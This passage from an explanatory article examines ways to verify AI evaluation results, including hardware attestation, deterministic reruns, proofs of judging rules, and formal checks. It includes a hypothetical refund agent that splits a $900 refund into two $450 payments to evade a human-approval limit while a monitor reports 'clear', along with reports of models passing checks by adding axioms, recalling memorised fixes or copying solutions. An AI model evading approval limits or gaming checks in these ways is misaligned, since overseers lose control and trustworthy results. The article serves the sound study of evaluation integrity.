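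If the classifier ran inside the enclave and its weights were part of the hashed audit material, the signature covers the whole execution claim that this classifier flagged 12 of the 500 replies this model gave to these prompts. If the classifier ran elsewhere, the enclave could at most have signed the replies, and whoever counted the toxic ones could have used a different classifier or a laxer threshold. An evaluator who wants an attested judge therefore has to put the judge's weights, rubric and threshold inside the enclave along with the tested model, though even then the signature is not evidence that the 12 replies were toxic.

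The three processor set-ups in the table ran the same 4-bit model, yet their toxicity rates ranged from 1.7% to 2.4%. Schnabl and colleagues attribute such differences to the random choice of words in the replies. A provider could therefore repeat an audit and publish the lowest score. The provider would need the auditor's cooperation, though, because each enclave has a fresh key and the auditor has to encrypt its material again for every run.

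### Enclaves with GPUs in late 2026

GPU attestation is now a commercial product. According to the survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), NVIDIA made its confidential mode generally available on the H100 in June 2024 and has since extended it to the H200 and Blackwell chips. The survey also lists several small companies that offer confidential inference in production, and a preview service from Microsoft Azure. *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026) notes that Google Cloud documents machines that combine an H100 with Intel's secure processors.

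A reader of such an attestation checks two signed reports. Intel's covers the software that started on the processor, and NVIDIA's covers the state of the GPU. The GPU releases the keys for its encrypted link to the processor only after the attestation passes. In tests of *EnclaveX* (2026), a system that adds a third report for the application, the full exchange took about 1.2 seconds.

Schnabl and colleagues expected GPU enclaves to reduce the overhead to perhaps five times, and noted that confidential mode did not yet work across several GPUs. Neither limit still holds. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, served a model with 229 billion weights on four GPUs, with encrypted links between them, and lost about 1.5% of throughput. Across their well-configured inference tests the loss was about 1–3%, compared with 30–40% for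 out-of-the-box software. Most of the difference comes from the commands that the processor sends to the GPU, each of which takes about 12 microseconds longer in confidential mode. In their test program, the model needed about 181 commands for each step. Confidential mode made a step take 2.41 times as long when the commands were sent one at a time, but only 1.04 times as long when they were bundled into one.

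A 3% slowdown would add less than a minute to the 20 minutes of GPU time that the 10,000 judge calls need, while FlashProve would take about 26 hours. Asad and Grunseid, who work for Confidential.ai, measured only speed and assumed the hardware was secure.

### Who has to be trusted with the chip

Readers of a hardware attestation must trust the manufacturer to build the chip properly and keep its signing keys secret. In the AWS prototype, the company that makes the secure hardware also runs the data centre. Researchers have broken several secure processors through side channels, malicious interrupts and tampering with memory. Because the signed measurements identify the software and firmware, readers can at least stop accepting a version once someone has found a flaw in it.

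Physical attacks are harder to defend against. Schnabl and colleagues rely on memory encryption to protect against an attacker with physical access to the machine. *PAL*M* (2026), a system for attesting properties of large models on Intel processors and H100s, excludes from its threat model attacks in which someone taps the memory connections or swaps the GPU. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* describes a general trend of designers giving up resistance to physical attacks in return for very low overhead.

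This matters more for evaluations than for most uses of the technology. A customer who rents a confidential machine mainly fears the cloud company, which has little to gain from attacking its own hardware. A developer that evaluates its own model benefits from a low harm score, and it may own the data centre and be able to open any machine in it. The evidence is therefore much stronger if the machine is held by the auditor or by a cloud company with no ties to the developer.

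Schnabl and colleagues suggest running the same audit on hardware from several makers, so that each reader can rely on the maker they trust. To fool a reader, a forger would then have to break the chip that reader trusts. But this approach weakens secrecy, because a flaw in any one of the chips could expose the weights and the test questions.

### Running the judge again

Instead of trusting a chip, a sceptic could run the judge again on the same replies and compare the verdicts. But an honest rerun may add the same numbers in a different order, and floating-point rounding, which led FlashProve and Sable to use integers, can then change the total. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and has to add 100 and four copies of 0.4. If it starts with 100, rounding removes each 0.4 and the total is 100. If it adds the small numbers first, it gets 1.6, and 101.6 rounds to 102. If this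 total is the judge's score for "harmless" and the score for "harmful" is 101, the verdict is "harmful" in the first case and "harmless" in the second.

GPUs split long sums among thousands of parallel threads, and different GPU models split them differently. RepOps, a software library by Arun and colleagues, fixes the order of the additions. Each entry of a matrix product is a separate sum, so the GPU can still compute many entries at once, but it adds the terms within each entry one after another. Two machines that run the computation correctly then get the same result down to the last bit.

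This reduces the GPU's parallelism. On an A100, an older data-centre GPU, inference with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model took 98% longer than with standard software. RepOps also supported only 32-bit arithmetic, which is slower than the 16-bit or smaller formats most providers use. It could use only one GPU at a time, so it couldn't run the largest judges.

Gensyn, the company behind this work, has used it to build a product called Judge. Gensyn's *Introducing Judge* contrasts it with judges behind closed interfaces, such as GPT-5, whose owners can update them without telling anyone. Judge's first job was to settle a prediction market in which AI models bet on the answer to a reasoning problem as evidence came in. In *Introducing REE*, Ortega, Decker and Boneville describe later Gensyn software that gives each run a receipt tying the model, prompt and settings to the output. Another party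 can check that nobody has altered the receipt, or can rerun the job and compare results. They write that a receipt can't show that the model is right or that a benchmark is well designed.

Rerunning the judge doesn't require trusting a hardware manufacturer, but whoever does it needs the judge's weights, the rubric and the replies. Gensyn's software supports more than 40 models, all of them open. A developer with a secret judge would have to give it to a second party, and everyone else would have to trust that party's report.

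*Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* (Pal, Zahran and colleagues, 2026) avoids the full rerun by accepting near matches on a small test. The user encrypts the prompt so that the provider can compute on it without reading it, and hides three test tokens at random positions in it. The user then compares the model's raw scores for those tokens with stored correct values. Rounding differences in honest runs moved the scores by a total of at most 10.9, while one step of extra training moved them by at least 471, so the test is a clear way to catch a substituted model. But the test tokens do not interact with the rest of the prompt, so a provider that leaves out one token of a 1,000-token prompt still passes 99.7% of the time. Computing on encrypted data is also slow, and the method requires public weights.

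### Settling a dispute between two servers

If two servers run the same judge and return different verdicts, at least one of them is wrong. A referee could run the judge again, but if it had enough computing power to do that, it would have little need for the servers. Refereed delegation, a procedure from cryptography, requires less computation and finds the first step on which the servers disagree.

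Anchuri and colleagues describe a version that uses bisection. Each server commits to its trace, in which every entry contains a number and a hash of all the earlier numbers. If the servers agree on one entry, they therefore agree on everything before it. Suppose the trace has 16 steps and one server made its first false entry at step 11.

1. The referee asks both servers for entry 8. The entries match, so the error comes later.
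2. The entries at step 12 differ, so the first error lies between steps 9 and 12.
3. The entries at step 10 match.
4. The entries at step 11 differ. The referee computes step 11 from the earlier numbers, on which both servers agree, and rejects the server that got it wrong.

Each question halves the range, so about 40 questions are enough even for a trace of 600 billion numbers, the size Solberg gives for one long sequence. Arun and colleagues use larger steps, with servers sending hashes for whole operations, such as one matrix multiplication. The referee recomputes only the first operation in dispute. This takes about a hundredth of the resources needed to run the model. The referee must get exactly the same numbers as an honest server, so the procedure depends on fixed-order arithmetic.

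The guarantee is exact as long as one server is honest, but it fails if both cheat in the same way. With the 98% overhead, the two servers together do about four times the work of a single ordinary run. Arun and colleagues point out that the servers must be unlikely to collude or share a fault, as they might if they rented from the same data centre, and that somebody has to pay them for the extra work. In an evaluation, the second server should therefore belong to someone with no stake in the score, and the developer should not choose it.

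### Checking one path through the trace

The main method of Anchuri and colleagues needs only one server. The developer runs the judge, commits to the trace and then reveals a few of its numbers. The checker picks a random value in the last layer and confirms that it follows from the values feeding into it:

a_j = φ(Σ w_ij a_i)

Here a_j is the value in question, the a_i are the values that feed into it, the w_ij are the committed weights that connect them, and φ is a fixed function. The checker then picks one of the a_i at random, checks it in the same way, and continues back to the input. Anchuri and colleagues check a path instead of isolated values because, in their experiments, different models had similar values in the early layers. A random check there would often pass even if the final answer was wrong.

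On Llama-2-7B, a model with 7 billion weights, the developer's commitment takes 5.8 milliseconds. A full proof by zkLLM, the 2024 system, took 388.3 seconds on the same machine. The path proof is larger, at about 3.4 MB compared with 183 kB for zkLLM's, but the checker can verify it in about 12 milliseconds.

The method achieves this saving by weakening soundness. It works well against a developer that secretly runs a different model. When Anchuri and colleagues compared the chat version of Llama-2-7B with its base model, the two left measurably different traces on all 25 test texts. The researchers also tried to forge traces. In the attack closest to changing a verdict, they swapped the scores of the model's most and least likely words and searched for intermediate values to match. The forged values always differed measurably from the true ones.

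A developer can cheat more simply, without reproducing the honest trace, by changing one number in the middle of the computation and calculating everything after it correctly. Only the check on the changed number would fail, and Anchuri and colleagues acknowledge that a single path through a layer of N values has at most a 1/N chance of finding it. In a layer of 4,096 values, the checker would need about 12,000 paths for a 95% chance of catching the change. At 3.4 MB each, the proofs would total about 40 GB, roughly three times the size of the model.

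Anchuri and colleagues leave full soundness for language models as an open problem, but they argue that it follows for models with two possible outputs, because a cheater can only flip the answer. That would cover a judge that answers "harmful" or "harmless". But a dishonest developer wants to flip the answer, and changing one large number in the middle of the computation may be enough to do it, so the 1/N limit seems to apply here too.

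The path check also reveals weights and intermediate values, so repeated checks would gradually expose a secret judge. The checker must choose the path after the developer has committed to the trace, and turning this exchange into a proof that anyone can check later is another open problem. Until then, a reader who took no part in the exchange has to trust whoever picked the path.

For a published percentage, sampling whole verdicts makes more sense than sampling numbers inside a verdict. To lower its score from 4% to 3%, the developer must change 100 of the 10,000 verdicts. An auditor with access to the judge can rerun a few hundred verdicts, chosen at random after publication, and will very probably find a changed one, as would a reader who samples full proofs. With fixed-order arithmetic, a single mismatch shows that the published verdicts did not all come from the committed judge.

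## The case for proving only the rules around the judge

A full proof, an enclave that contains the judge and an exact rerun all require the judge's weights. Many evaluators don't have them, because they rent access to another company's judge over the internet. But they control what happens to the judge's answers. In the running example, a program contains the rules for what score makes a reply "harmful", what to do when the judge gives no usable verdict, and how to calculate the percentage. The program is ordinary code that gives the same result every time, so proving that it ran correctly takes the developer little computation.

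Supporters of this approach would prove those steps and state that they are assuming the rest. Such a proof could show whether the developer reached 4% by counting 1,000 unscored replies as harmless, when leaving them out would have given 4.4%. Neither this proof nor a proof of the judge's whole computation could show that the 400 flags are right.

### Mnemom's two stages

Mnemom makes software that monitors AI agents, which are language models that take actions such as sending messages or changing files. Each agent has an Alignment Card that lists its declared values and limits. Agents often write out their reasoning before they act, and Mnemom's software compares this reasoning with the card. Garden, in *The First Zero-Knowledge Proof of AI Safety Judgment*, describes how it reaches a verdict:

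1. An analysis model reads the reasoning and the card and writes a list of observations, giving the category and severity of each concern.
2. A fixed program applies weights and thresholds to the list and returns "clear", "review needed" or "boundary violation".

Mnemom proves only that the fixed program ran correctly, using a zkVM called RISC Zero, at a claimed cost of about $0.005 a proof. It also signs each verdict and links the verdicts with hashes, so that later changes to the record can be detected. This is the vendor's own account, and few outsiders seem to have examined it, since Mnemom's most popular GitHub repositories have only seven stars each.

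One of Garden's two reasons for leaving the analysis model unproved is cost, which Garden puts at $1,000 to $10,000 or more for each proof of a large model's output. That figure is out of date for models with public weights. Solberg estimates 6.4 cents for 4,096 tokens, only about 13 times the price of a rule proof. Lack of access is now a better reason. The sample code on the package page for Mnemom's *Agent Integrity Protocol* sends the agent's reasoning to a small Claude model through Anthropic's API, and only Anthropic could prove what that model computed.

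Garden's other reason is that proving the analysis model's work would show only what the model wrote, and its observations could still be wrong. This is true, but a proof of the rules doesn't show that the verdict is correct either. A proof of the analysis model's work would at least show that the model, not the operator, wrote the observations. Later in the same post, Garden says proving the model's full computation would close the gap left by its mistakes, which contradicts the earlier and better argument.

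The post is otherwise frank about the limits of Mnemom's claims. The analysis model may miss a subtle violation, misjudge its severity or report a problem that doesn't exist. Garden compares the proof to evidence that an auditor followed a stated method, which doesn't show that the method catches everything. Mnemom also publishes the hash that summarises its whole log, so a compromised operator could publish a different one. Mnemom adds in the protocol's documentation that sophisticated adversarial text can fool the analysis model and that the software can't analyse agents whose reasoning is hidden.

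### A valid proof of "clear"

Suppose an agent handles refunds for a shop, and its card requires human approval for any refund above $500. The shop owes a customer $900. The agent writes that it will send two refunds of $450 so that neither needs approval, which plainly evades the limit.

Suppose also that an observation with a severity of 7 or more gives "boundary violation", one between 3 and 6 gives "review needed", and anything else gives "clear". If the analysis model flags the trick with a severity of 8, the verdict is "boundary violation". But the model identifies only two refunds below $500 and returns an empty list. The fixed program therefore returns "clear", and the zkVM produces a valid proof that the program applied the rules correctly.

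The signature and the hashes are valid too, because nobody has altered anything. In the sample code for *Agent Integrity Protocol*, a "clear" verdict lets the agent proceed, so the shop sends $900 without the approval it required.

### Who wrote the observations

Suppose the analysis model did detect the trick, but the operator deleted its observation before running the rules. The fixed program again receives an empty list and returns "clear" with a valid proof, so an outsider can't tell this case from an honest mistake.

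Let o be the list of observations, t the thresholds, R the rules and y the verdict. According to Garden, o and t are both private inputs to the proof. Unless something else ties them down, the proof shows only that the operator knew some o and t for which

y = R(o, t).

For "clear", this is true whatever the agent wrote, because an empty list always gives "clear". The operator could also keep the real observations and raise the thresholds to 11. The certificate includes hashes of the agent's reasoning, the card and the other material the analysis model read, but these hashes fix only the model's input and not its output.

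The operator can easily fix the thresholds in advance by publishing a commitment to them, and later prove that it used the committed values. One Ethereum Improvement Proposal, a proposed standard for the Ethereum blockchain, takes this approach. Its record of a verdict includes a hash of the secret policy, a reference to the action judged, a single-use number and an expiry time. A zero-knowledge proof shows that the committed policy permitted the action.

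An operator can commit to invented observations, so it also has to show that the analysis model wrote them. Secure hardware can provide much of that evidence, even when the model belongs to another company. In *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*, Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026) put an agent and its guardrail, a check that screens what the agent receives or sends, inside an AWS enclave. The guardrail used Llama Guard 3, a safety classifier with 8 billion weights. The enclave signs a hash of the public guardrail code and a hash of the user's message and the agent's reply, while the agent itself stays private. In simulated attacks, verification failed whenever someone changed the guardrail code, the reply or the signed statement.

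The enclave's code called the classifier through an outside service, so the signature shows only which service the code was written to call and how it handled the answer. This removes the weakness in a proof of the rules alone, which is that readers have to trust the operator to pass on the answer unchanged. They still have to trust the service to run the model it names. An operator who used this method for Mnemom's analysis model could put the fixed rules in the same enclave. The zero-knowledge proof would then add little, except for readers who distrust the hardware.

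Responses took 25% to 38% longer in the enclave, and the machine cost $0.192 an hour, compared with $0.0104 for a small ordinary one. On a dataset of toxic chat messages, the classifier found only 54% of the unsafe items, and 41% of the items it flagged were safe. At that rate, about 46 of every 100 unsafe messages would get through with valid attestations. A dishonest developer could deliberately get more through, because the guardrail is public and the developer can practise getting past it in private.

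Operators who are willing to publish the observations don't need a zero-knowledge proof. *verification family* (2026), an Internet-Draft (a working document proposed for internet standards), describes receipts that let a reader recompute the verdict from signed inputs. Mnemom's rules run in milliseconds, so a reader could easily do this and would no longer need to trust the zkVM. The security company zkSecurity reports that its tests found seven bugs in three other zkVMs and reproduced a known soundness bug in RISC Zero.

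### What random proving detects

Mnemom proves every "boundary violation" verdict and a random 10% of the others. If an operator misapplies the rules to a verdict and that verdict is selected, the operator can't produce a valid proof. Each such verdict has a 90% chance of not being selected, so if there are k of them, the chance that at least one is selected is

1 − 0.9^k.

| Verdicts with misapplied rules | Chance of detecting at least one |
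|---|---|
| 1 | 10% |
| 5 | 41% |
| 10 | 65% |
| 22 | 90% |
| 44 | 99% |

This protects a published percentage well. To reduce 4% to 3%, the developer would have to change 100 verdicts, and the chance of escaping detection would be about one in 38,000. But a 10% chance of detection is too low for an agent that can do serious damage with a single action. Proving every "boundary violation" verdict doesn't help much, because an operator who wants to hide a violation will change the verdict to "clear", and Mnemom proves only a tenth of "clear" verdicts.

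The formula assumes that the operator can't influence the selection. Garden says that the software chooses what to prove only after the analysis is complete, so the analysis can't be tailored to the selection, but it describes no way for an outsider to check how the selection was made. A developer could avoid the problem by proving every verdict. At Garden's price, proofs for all 10,000 verdicts in the running example would cost $50. Proving only the 400 flags and a tenth of the rest would cost $6.80, but the saving is too small to justify the weaker check.

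Neither approach detects a false observation. The refund agent's "clear" verdict passes however often the auditor selects it.

### Koomullil's trust boundary

*Proof-Carrying Certificates for LLM Pipelines* (Koomullil, 2026) gives a more general version of the argument. It divides an AI system with a trust boundary. Language models and human experts are below the boundary, and they pass structured data such as lists and scores to fixed calculations above it. Lean, the proof-checking program used for FlashProve, then checks the calculations.

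Koomullil calls this computational verification, which checks that an output meets a stated specification given the system's inputs. For example, it can check that supported claims make up exactly 82.3% of an answer by weight. Koomullil doesn't attempt semantic verification, which would establish that the answer is true of the world, for instance that a diagnosis is correct. The two terms correspond roughly to the execution and semantic claims about the 4%, except that Koomullil's certificates don't show that a particular model produced the inputs.

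Lean can list every assumption that a proof depends on. In Koomullil's system, some assumptions are basic axioms of Lean, some are standard theorems that still need linking to Lean's library, and some concern cryptography, such as the security of the hash function. Further work could remove the gaps in mathematics and cryptography. Five other assumptions, which Koomullil calls oracles, will remain because they depend on the judgement of models or people or on how a model was sampled.

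| Oracle | What has to be true | Evidence an operator should have |
|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | Rewordings labelled as equivalent really keep the meaning | Results on a separate set of labelled paraphrases |
| Signed support | A model correctly judged whether each source supports or contradicts each claim | Agreement with expert labels in the same field |
| Decomposition | The list of separate claims means the same as the original answer | Tests of whether the answer can be rebuilt from the list |
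| Step confidence | Each step of reasoning is at least as likely to be right as its score implies | Agreement with people's grades for each step |
| Independent samples | Repeated outputs were independent draws | Records of the random seeds and the model's state |

The signed-support oracle is a judge model. Koomullil uses it to check answers against source documents. One model splits an answer into separate claims, each with a weight for its importance. The judge gives every claim a score for how strongly the sources support it and another for how strongly they contradict it. Fixed thresholds then label the claim as supported, contradicted, contested (both) or unknown (neither). The system releases the answer only if

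S ≥ θₑ and C ≤ θᵣ,

where S is the share of the total weight on supported claims, C is the share on contradicted and contested claims, and θₑ and θᵣ are limits that the operator sets.

In one of Koomullil's invented examples, a medical answer contains five claims with a total weight of 8. The claims about the diagnosis, the drug and how often to take it are supported, and together they weigh 6. The claim that an allergy check found no problem weighs 1.5 and counts as contradicted, because it scores 0.45 for support and 0.71 for contradiction. The fifth claim, about follow-up appointments, is unknown. The supported share of the weight, S, is therefore 75%, and the contradicted share, C, is about 19%. A system that limits C to 5% blocks the answer.

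If the judge had misread the patient's record and scored the allergy claim 0.80 for support and 0.10 for contradiction, S would be about 94% and C would be zero. With θₑ at 90%, the system would release the answer with a valid certificate, even though the record lists the patient as allergic to the drug. The same would happen if the judge read the record correctly but the record was wrong.

Koomullil proves in Lean that C is within its limit whenever a certificate marks an answer as released. The proof is short because the release rule is part of the definition of a certificate, so Koomullil describes it as a result about the gate, not about contradictions in the world.

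### The grounding pilot

Koomullil tested this gate on HotpotQA, a public set of questions whose answers combine facts from several passages. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote short answers from the relevant passages, and GPT-5 acted as the judge. To create errors, Koomullil had GPT-5 alter one claim in each of 300 answers, for example by negating it. Koomullil kept the 264 altered answers that at least two of three models labeled as contradicted by the sources, and left another 203 answers unaltered.

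| Method | Planted errors caught | Unaltered answers blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Gate, θₑ = 0.5 | 100% | 6.4% |
| Gate, θₑ = 0.9 | 100% | 22.7% |
| The judge's contradiction scores alone | 97.7% | 4.4% |
| Gate, θₑ = 0.5, judge reads one passage at a time | 100% | 35.0% |

The gate caught every planted error and wrongly blocked 6.4% of the unaltered answers. The judge's contradiction scores alone did almost as well, catching six fewer errors and blocking four fewer good answers. The pilot is therefore mainly evidence about GPT-5 as a judge. It is not evidence for the proof, because the same rules in unproved code would have given the same verdicts.

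The last row of the table is also about the judge. When GPT-5 read the passages one at a time instead of together, it failed to recognise claims that combined facts from several of them, and false blocks rose from 6.4% to 35%. This change was below the trust boundary, and the certificates would have been valid either way.

There are several reasons not to expect the same results elsewhere. One author ran the test on one dataset, and planted errors may be easier to spot than a model's own mistakes. The panel removed 36 altered answers, which may have included the harder cases. GPT-5 planted the errors, was part of the panel and judged the answers, so the test may have favoured errors GPT-5 recognises well. Koomullil reports that all six of the pilot's hypotheses passed, but had reworded three of them after earlier runs. The false-block rate was 6.4% at the lowest threshold tested, but 22.7%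 at 0.9, the threshold registered in advance. Even for planted errors, catching all 264 is compatible with a true miss rate of about 1%.

Koomullil also tested rules with no learned judge. An agent worked with files in a closed-off folder, and its actions were allowed only if they met Lean-checked conditions. Koomullil inserted 18 actions classed as unsafe. The conditions blocked 12 of them, while a simple list of forbidden patterns blocked 5. Five of the six that passed were deletions within the permitted number. The other moved a recently changed file, which passed because the conditions for moving files didn't include a check on their age. The system applied its rules correctly in all six cases, so the fault was in the rules themselves or in Koomullil's classification of the actions as unsafe.

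### Whether naming the assumption is enough

Koomullil claims to make the dependence on models "named, machine-auditable, and rejectable" instead of hidden in a confidence score, but doesn't claim to remove it. A hospital that doesn't trust GPT-5 to read drug labels can reject any certificate that depends on it. This is an advantage over reporting only "4% harmful", because readers can't tell from that figure that a model did the judging.

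But naming an assumption doesn't show how often it fails. A certificate would list "signed support" in the same way whether its judge was right 99% of the time or missed nearly half of the unsafe items, as Llama Guard 3 did. Koomullil therefore requires operators to maintain evidence for each oracle. They should re-test the signed-support judge every month and whenever they change the model or the documents. Koomullil doesn't consider a system auditable without this evidence, even if every Lean check passes.

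Readers may see the word "proof" and assume it covers everything. Garden's post makes this mistake easy because it opens with the promise "No trust required" and ends by telling readers to trust nothing, while the section on what Mnemom doesn't claim comes well down the page. Jin and colleagues call this a "misalignment of trust" and warn developers not to advertise proof that a guardrail ran as proof of safety.

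Koomullil's own design carries some of this risk. It includes a summary card for each answer, specified but not yet built, with "certified" as the best of four verdicts. The card's consistency check allows this label only if the contradicted share is zero, but it doesn't check the contested or unknown shares. An answer with 30% of its weight on contested claims could therefore pass with the label. Koomullil leaves limits on the contested and unknown shares to a separate policy that each user of the cards sets, which works only if people read more than the label.

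Proving only the rules is most useful when they strongly affect the final verdict and the reader already has good reason to accept the judge. Mnemom's weights and thresholds can change many verdicts, so it helps to know that the operator applied them as stated. In the running example, the judge outputs "harmful" or "harmless" and the rules do little more than count. A proof of the count would prevent one kind of manipulation, but the developer could still alter the verdicts before counting them. An honest label for that certificate would list the count as proved and the named judge as the developer's unproved claim about where the verdicts came from. It would also include how often that judge was wrong in its most recent test.

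## The case for replacing the judge with a formal check

A figure like "4% harmful" depends on a judge model that makes mistakes, no matter how much of the pipeline a developer proves. Some questions don't need a judge. If a model answers that 391 is 17 × 23, a program can check the answer by multiplying the two numbers, so no panel has to label it.

Supporters of formal checks want evaluators to ask, wherever possible, questions that a fixed program can settle. A judge can produce a verdict, y = J(x, r), that differs from the reference label, H(x). If the question is whether a fixed program V accepts the answer, V's output is the reference label, so evidence that V ran correctly is also evidence that the verdict is true. Anyone who has the answer can also run V again. The evaluator still has to choose a V that tests the right thing.

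### Answers that are hard to find and easy to check

Multiplication is too easy to tell strong models apart. A more useful question is hard to answer but has an answer that a program can check quickly. Complexity theorists call the evidence for such an answer a certificate. Shu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Interactive Proofs as a Unified Framework*, give the standard definition: the answer to a yes-or-no question x is yes exactly when there is some certificate w, of limited length, for which a fast program V returns

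V(x, w) = 1.

Boolean satisfiability, or SAT, is the best-known example. A SAT problem lists conditions on variables that can each be true or false, and asks for values that meet every condition. This one has three variables:

- a, or b
- not a, or c
- not b, or not c
- a, or not b

There are eight ways to set the variables. The first condition rules out the two in which a and b are both false, the second rules out the two in which a is true and c is false, and the third rules out the two in which b and c are both true. That leaves either a and c true with b false, or b true with a and c false. The last condition rules out the second option, so a and c are true and b is false.

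A problem with 300 variables would have about 2 × 10⁹⁰ possible settings, and no known method is fast on every such problem. But checking a proposed answer takes only one pass through the list of conditions. A program can also confirm that a problem has a single answer. *EnigmaForge* (2026), which hides logic puzzles in stories, does this by adding a condition that bans the known answer and checking that no other answer remains.

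Solving a discrete logarithm problem means finding which power of one number leaves a given remainder when divided by a prime. For example, if the prime is 101, the power of 2 that leaves 14 is the 10th, because 2¹⁰ is 1,024, or 10 × 101 + 14. For a well-chosen prime hundreds of digits long, checking an answer takes a few thousand multiplications, but no known method would let an ordinary computer find it in a reasonable time. An evaluator can therefore set the difficulty by choosing the size of the prime.

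### P4Bench: public problems and private answers

If an evaluator publishes a test with its answers, later models may train on both and repeat the answers from memory. Many evaluators therefore keep the whole test secret, but outsiders then have to trust them to write sound problems, run the test and report the scores. *P4Bench*, a workshop paper by Zhao, Zhang and colleagues from the machine-learning conference ICML 2026, proposes publishing the problems and keeping only the answers private.

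1. The organiser publishes a set of SAT and discrete logarithm problems.
2. A provider gives the problems to its model and collects the answers.
3. For each answer, the provider produces a zk-SNARK, a short zero-knowledge proof that needs no exchange of messages with the checker. The proof shows that the provider holds an answer that solves the problem.
4. Anyone can check the proof against the public problem without learning the answer.

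SAT suits this because its conditions translate easily into equations. If 1 stands for true and 0 for false, the condition "a, or b" in the example above becomes (1 − a)(1 − b) = 0, which holds only if a or b is 1. The other three become a(1 − c) = 0, bc = 0 and (1 − a)b = 0. The values a = 1, b = 0 and c = 1 satisfy all four, and the provider proves that it knows such values without revealing them. The proof covers four small products, whereas a proof that a judge model ran covers billions. Discrete logarithms need more arithmetic, but still only a chain of multiplications.

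Private answers to programming questions are much harder. South and colleagues point out that the provider would have to prove both that the hidden code came from the model's tokens in the right order and that it ran correctly and gave the right output.

Zhao and colleagues report that P4Bench separates frontier models effectively and that its proofs are practical to make and check. But a proof that the provider holds an answer doesn't show how it found the answer. Free SAT-solving programs can handle many large problems, and a provider could run one and claim that its model found the answer. Shu and colleagues similarly object that an agent can solve earlier benchmarks of graph problems and small puzzles by writing code.

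To show that the named model found the answer, the provider would also need an execution proof like FlashProve's, covering the model's whole solution. And secrecy does not stop a provider from training its next model on answers it has already found. The "contamination-proof" in the paper's title therefore refers only to protection against leaks from other people.

### From certificates to proofs and tests

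Some questions have no known short certificate. One example is whether two networks of points and lines remain different however their points are relabeled. A checker can test a claim that they differ by repeatedly picking one network at random in secret, shuffling its labels and asking the model which one it was. A capable model can always answer correctly if the networks differ, but it can only guess if they are the same. The chance of guessing correctly 23 times in a row is about one in eight million.

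Shu and colleagues include such exchanges in Merlin-Bench, a set of 100 cases in which a model must convince a fixed program. Averaged over three runs, GPT-5.6 Sol passed 62 cases and the weaker GPT-5.6 Terra passed 41. No judge model was involved in the scoring. But the scores depend on more than reasoning. Among the 40 cases that need several rounds of messages, Sol found the right method but still failed in eight, and Terra did so in seven. Some runs failed because the model mishandled the message format or its tools.

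Proof assistants such as Lean extend the idea to mathematics and software. A person writes a theorem in Lean's formal language, the model writes a proof, and a small program checks every step. *s2n-bignum-bench* (2026) uses another proof assistant to test models on 2,284 statements about code from a cryptography library. A proof of such a statement can cover every input to the code, while an ordinary test tries only a few.

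Proof assistants let users leave placeholders for missing proofs and add axioms, statements the software accepts without proof. A model could pass the check by adding the theorem it was asked to prove as an axiom. *s2n-bignum-bench* therefore scans submissions for new axioms and forbidden placeholders. *Theory-Scale Auto-Formalization of Logic for Computer Science* (2026), a project that translated a body of logic into Lean, also rejects a list of known tricks.

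For most software, evaluators rely on unit tests, short programs that run the code and compare its results with expected ones. Unit tests are much easier to write than formal proofs, but they have turned out to be unreliable for measuring whether code is correct.

### Correct code that fails the tests

SWE-bench Verified has 500 problems from open-source Python projects. For each one, a model receives a description of a fault and the code from before a programmer fixed it. The model passes if its changes satisfy hidden tests taken from the programmer's fix. OpenAI compiled the set in 2024 after three experts reviewed each candidate problem.

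OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 of these problems. At least six software engineers reviewed each one, and a further team rechecked any fault they found. OpenAI concludes that at least 59.4% of the audited problems have tests that reject correct solutions. In 35.5%, the tests required a particular implementation, and in 18.8% they checked for behaviour that the description didn't mention. Another 5.1% had miscellaneous faults.

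One problem asked for diagrams that use the type hints in Python code. Its tests imported a function called `get_annotation`, a name that appears nowhere in the description, so a working solution that used any other name would fail before its behavior was tested. Another problem came from a fix for three separate faults, and its tests covered all three even though the description covered only one.

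The 59.4% applies only to the 138 of the benchmark's 500 problems that OpenAI audited, which it chose because its o3 model had not solved them consistently in 64 attempts. It amounts to 82 problems, or about 16% of the full benchmark.

A model can pass overly strict tests, which would otherwise lower its score, if it has memorised the original fix. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible to solve from their descriptions. In one, the tests required a parameter called `edit_only`, which the description didn't clearly ask for. In its written reasoning, GPT-5.2 recalled that a later version of the software had added it. A provider could validly prove that the model's code passed these tests, but the result would partly measure what the model had memorised.

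### Incomplete code that passes

OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement and later audited it as well. *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* covers the benchmark's 731 public tasks, on which frontier models' pass rate had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. An automatic filter flagged 286 tasks for closer review. A researcher working with AI agents judged 200 of them broken (27.4% of the 731), while software engineers, with five reviewing each task, judged 249 broken (34.1%). OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks are broken and withdrew its recommendation.

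Many of the faults were again tests that were too strict or descriptions that left out requirements. But some tests were so lax that they let incomplete solutions pass. The engineers named this as the main fault in 9.4% of all tasks, while the agents and researcher did so in 4.1%. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a post on the forum LessWrong, had already reported that lax tests were the most common fault in an audit of 100 random tasks. The difference may come from how each audit chose its tasks. OpenAI's filter partly used records of failed attempts, and very lax tests produce few failures.

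If about 70% of the tasks are sound, a model that passes 80.3% must have passed some of the broken ones. Lax tests, memorized solutions or lucky guesses about unstated requirements could explain this. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks models, had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied solutions from the projects' edit histories. Copied code passes as readily as original code because the tests check only how the code behaves.

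These failures weaken the claim that formal checks avoid the problems of judges. A judge that rejects a correct program may accept it on the next run, but a faulty test rejects it every time, so repeated runs can't expose the mistake. However, the fault in a formal check is in a short public file, where an engineer can find and correct it for everyone.

### A valid proof of the wrong theorem

Mathematics seems safer, because a Lean proof covers every case of the theorem. But, as with Succinct's proof for VEIL, a person still has to judge whether the formal statement is the intended one. *The Faithfulness Gap* (2026) illustrates the difficulty with a standard result, that every continuous function f on a compact set K attains its maximum. (For sets of real numbers, "compact" means closed and bounded.) Lean accepts all three of these versions as well-formed statements:

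- If K is not empty, there is an x in K such that f(y) ≤ f(x) for every y in K.
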